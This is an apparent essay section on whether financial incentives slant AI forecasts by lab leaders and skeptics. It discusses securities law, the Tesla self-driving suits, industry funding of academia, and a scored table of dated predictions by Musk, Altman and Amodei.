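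Private information makes a forecast more valuable, but it also makes slanting harder to catch, because outsiders can't look at the same evidence. Suppose a lab leader has seen early results for next year's model. If he reported honestly, he would predict a big advance 90% of the time when one was coming and 20% of the time when none was, for a likelihood ratio of 4.5. But because he is about to raise money, he predicts an advance 98% of the time when one is coming and 70% of the time when none is, which lowers the ratio to 1.4. An honest outsider who predicts an advance 60% of the time when one is coming and 40% of the time when none is has a ratio of 1.5. In this example, the incentive makes the lab leader's prediction of an advance slightly weaker evidence than the outsider's, despite his inside information.

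The example's numbers are invented, and an insider with only a mild bias would still be well ahead. Lab leaders' advantage is probably large for forecasts of the next six to twelve months and much smaller for the next decade, because nobody has trained the models of 2032 yet. Readers therefore have a reason to take a lab leader's short-term forecasts more seriously than the long-term ones.

### Legal responsibility for forecasts

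Listed companies and their executives can be sued for deceiving investors, while a commentator who is badly wrong about AI usually faces no lawsuit. Lab leaders therefore seem more accountable, though American law gives forecasts special protection.

The rule, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers private lawsuits against listed companies and the people who speak for them. Investors who sue over a forecast lose if the company labeled it as a forecast and included meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the executive who made the forecast knew it was false. The rule doesn't require companies to update a forecast later.

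This protection doesn't cover unlisted companies, such as OpenAI, or anything a company says in connection with its initial public offering. The law professor Amanda Rose told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the exclusion in practice prevents nearly all public projections by management around an offering. Anthropic could therefore warn at length in its prospectus that AI might be catastrophic, but its lawyers would have been nervous about a prediction of when AI would match a Nobel laureate.

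Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars have tested the law. In February 2023, an investor sued Tesla and Musk over statements made since 2019 about the safety and abilities of Tesla's driving software and when it would be ready. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that the trial judge found most of the statements too general, not false when Musk and Tesla made them, or covered by the protection for forecasts. Insurance Journal (2024) adds that Musk made nearly \$34 billion in profit by selling Tesla shares during those four years. The judge did not accept this as evidence that he was cashing out at other shareholders' expense. (He used much of the money to pay taxes and buy Twitter.)

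An appeals court upheld the dismissal in December 2025 (Perera, *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*, 2025) and refused to reconsider (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). According to *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*, the court treated some of Musk's statements about timing as opinions, which investors can't sue over, and found that the investors had not shown that the others contradicted what he knew at the time. Tesla had told California regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement".

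The courts found only that the investors hadn't shown Musk's forecasts to be lies, not that the forecasts were reasonable. The law is stricter about claims of existing fact than about forecasts. In 2018, Musk and Tesla each paid \$20 million to settle SEC charges over his tweet that he had secured funding to take Tesla private.

Commentators have no duty to investors, so lab leaders at listed companies are more accountable for what they say about revenue, contracts and existing products. A commentator who lies about a company while trading its shares can also face fraud charges, however. For forecasts that AI will surpass people by a certain year, the two sides' incentives are close to symmetric, because neither is likely to face consequences for being wrong. A few skeptics have made themselves more accountable than the law requires, as Marcus did with his bets and Brooks with his scorecard.

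### Industry money in universities

A researcher who criticizes AI companies may depend on them for grants, computing power and jobs for students. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academic research to the tobacco industry's funding of health research. They looked up who had funded the AI faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of the professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They argued that such money lets companies influence which questions researchers ask and which critics become prominent.

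The dependence seems to have grown since then. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Mohamed Abdalla, Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues examined 78,187 publications on language processing and found that industry's presence among authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They also found that in 2021 industry's largest models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. A professor who wants to test a claim about the most capable models therefore usually needs a company's permission or its product.

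These studies show who pays, but not that the money changed anyone's forecast. The tobacco comparison is also limited because cigarette companies wanted scientists to doubt something that independent research had established, while researchers still disagree about whether scaling leads to AGI. If industry money had silenced academics on that question, AAAI's survey of mostly academic respondents would hardly have found so much doubt about scaling. Companies may have more influence over which subjects researchers avoid, such as harm caused by a sponsor's product.

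Critics inside a company can have more to lose, as Gebru's case suggests. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024 because he feared the company would not act responsibly as it approached AGI, refused to sign, although he thought it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after Vox reported on it, and he kept his equity. The agreements discouraged all criticism of the company, including criticism from people like Kokotajlo who expected AI to advance very quickly.

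Lab leaders can withhold computing time from their critics and influence whether the critics' students find jobs. Skeptics have no comparable power over lab leaders, though someone like Gary Marcus can embarrass Sam Altman. Speaking out is therefore riskier for skeptics, which probably makes public criticism of the labs rarer than private criticism. The risk is much smaller for skeptics who already have tenure, an audience or a company of their own.

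### Dated forecasts by Musk, Altman and Amodei

Lab leaders often give dates, so readers can score some of their forecasts. The list below includes clear successes and failures, but it isn't a complete record of what any of the three has predicted.

| Forecaster | Forecast, and when he made it | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | A Tesla will drive itself across the United States (2016) | End of 2017 | Missed |
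| Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road (2019) | End of 2020 | Missed |
| Musk | AI vastly smarter than people in under five years (July 2020) | July 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | AI companies will run short of electricity for their chips (early 2024) | End of 2025 | Met; Microsoft's chief executive said in late 2025 that he had chips he couldn't plug in |
| Musk | AI smarter than any one person (April 2024) | End of 2025 | Missed |
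| Musk | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level (August 2026) | End of 2027 | Open |
| Altman | Software will read legal documents and give medical advice (March 2021) | March 2026 | Met |
| Altman | AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output (January 2025) | End of 2025 | Partly met, mostly in programming |
| Altman | AI will probably produce novel insights (June 2025) | End of 2026 | Met, most clearly in mathematics |
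| Amodei | AI could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation (August 2023) | August 2026 | Roughly met |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code (March 2025) | September 2025 | Missed for programmers in general |
| Amodei | AI could lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet (September 2026) | September 2027 | Open |

Musk has a poor record of predicting AI progress, as his postponements show. Marcus says that Musk changed only the date of his 2024 prediction, from 2025 to 2027. The new version also leaves out physical work and requires superhuman ability at every digital task. It is still fair to call this a postponement, because an AI that was smarter than any one person in 2025 would presumably have managed most digital work soon afterward.

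If a forecast moves back by a year every year, the event never gets any closer. Musk's predicted date moved back 24 months in the 28 months between April 2024 and August 2026. His record is a little better over a longer period. In July 2020 he predicted about mid-2025, and six years later he gave a date about two and a half years after that. In 2022 he gave a later date than any of these, 2029.

Owning an AI lab doesn't explain all of Musk's early dates for advanced AI. When he gave one in July 2020, he had left OpenAI's board and had not yet founded xAI, although he was already selling Tesla's driving software. The order of events therefore helps defend him against the charge that commercial interest shaped his view, though less than it helps LeCun.

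Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and might write essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, he said the 90% prediction had come true for many teams at Anthropic, but most programmers elsewhere were still writing much of their own code. He may have generalized from the programmers he saw every day, which is a natural mistake for someone with inside information. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so his forecast was too early and too broad, but right about where programming was going. A software company would have been in trouble if it had stopped hiring programmers in September 2025 because of Amodei, or ignored AI tools for the next year because of Zitron.

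Altman's forecasts have done better partly because he often hedges them with "may" or "probably". In the *Time* interview he said that a year earlier he hadn't thought AI was on a short-term path to superintelligence, but that he now thought it might be. He was admitting that he had been too cautious, though this admission is convenient for the head of a company preparing to sell shares. OpenAI's recent revenue was nearly 20% below its internal target, which suggests that the company was too optimistic about sales.

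All the clear misses in the table were predictions that named too early a date. This looks like the opposite of the skeptics' record, and part of it has the same innocent explanation. Someone who predicts that something will happen by a certain year can be wrong only by naming too early a year, just as Brooks can be wrong only by naming too late a year. Lab leaders who believe in scaling would also make these errors even if they owned no shares.

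Lab leaders have been right about the direction of progress despite their self-interest. People who said in 2022 and 2023 that language models would keep improving, and would soon do valuable work in programming and mathematics, were closer to the truth than people who said progress was ending. Many of those who predicted improvement stood to gain from saying so. Being right about the direction doesn't show that their dates for superintelligence are right, and those dates are better judged against their record of predicting dates.

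### Can anyone tell whether the money changed a forecast?

Nobody has measured how much incentives change the forecasts of either group. The closest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where there was no large difference between the forecasts of people in industry and those of everybody else. But the lab leaders Musk and Amodei have given dates around 2026 or 2027 for something like human-level AI, while the panel's median expert said 2050.

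That gap could come from incentives, from inside information, or from selection, since people who expect AI to take decades seldom found companies to build it within a few years. Lab leaders' private messages offer some evidence of whether they slant their public statements. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public emails from the company's early years. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. In 2017, two of their cofounders warned them that whoever controlled AGI could become a dictator.

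These emails are good evidence that OpenAI's founders took AGI seriously before they had anything to sell. They are much weaker evidence about whether Altman or Musk now skews his AGI forecasts by two or three years, and no lawsuit has produced comparable emails from the best-known skeptics. Nobody knows whether incentives affect the views of skeptics and lab leaders equally. There is no good reason to assume that the much larger sums at the labs have no effect, or that the effect is proportional to the sums.

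Financial interests on the labs' side have become easier to find. Anyone can now look up how many shares Amodei owns, and should be able to do the same for OpenAI's major shareholders if the company goes public next year as planned. Zitron's client list and Marcus's speaking fees are private, but the sums are small enough that not knowing them matters less.

Bad forecasts are hard to detect on both sides, but for different reasons. Skeptics' forecasts about what AI cannot do have no deadline, so one can stand until a model refutes it, as chatbots did with LeCun's example of the table. Musk's forecasts have dates, and when those pass he replaces them with new ones. A reader who keeps the old forecasts can ask the skeptic which result would change his mind and ask the lab leader what happened to the last date.
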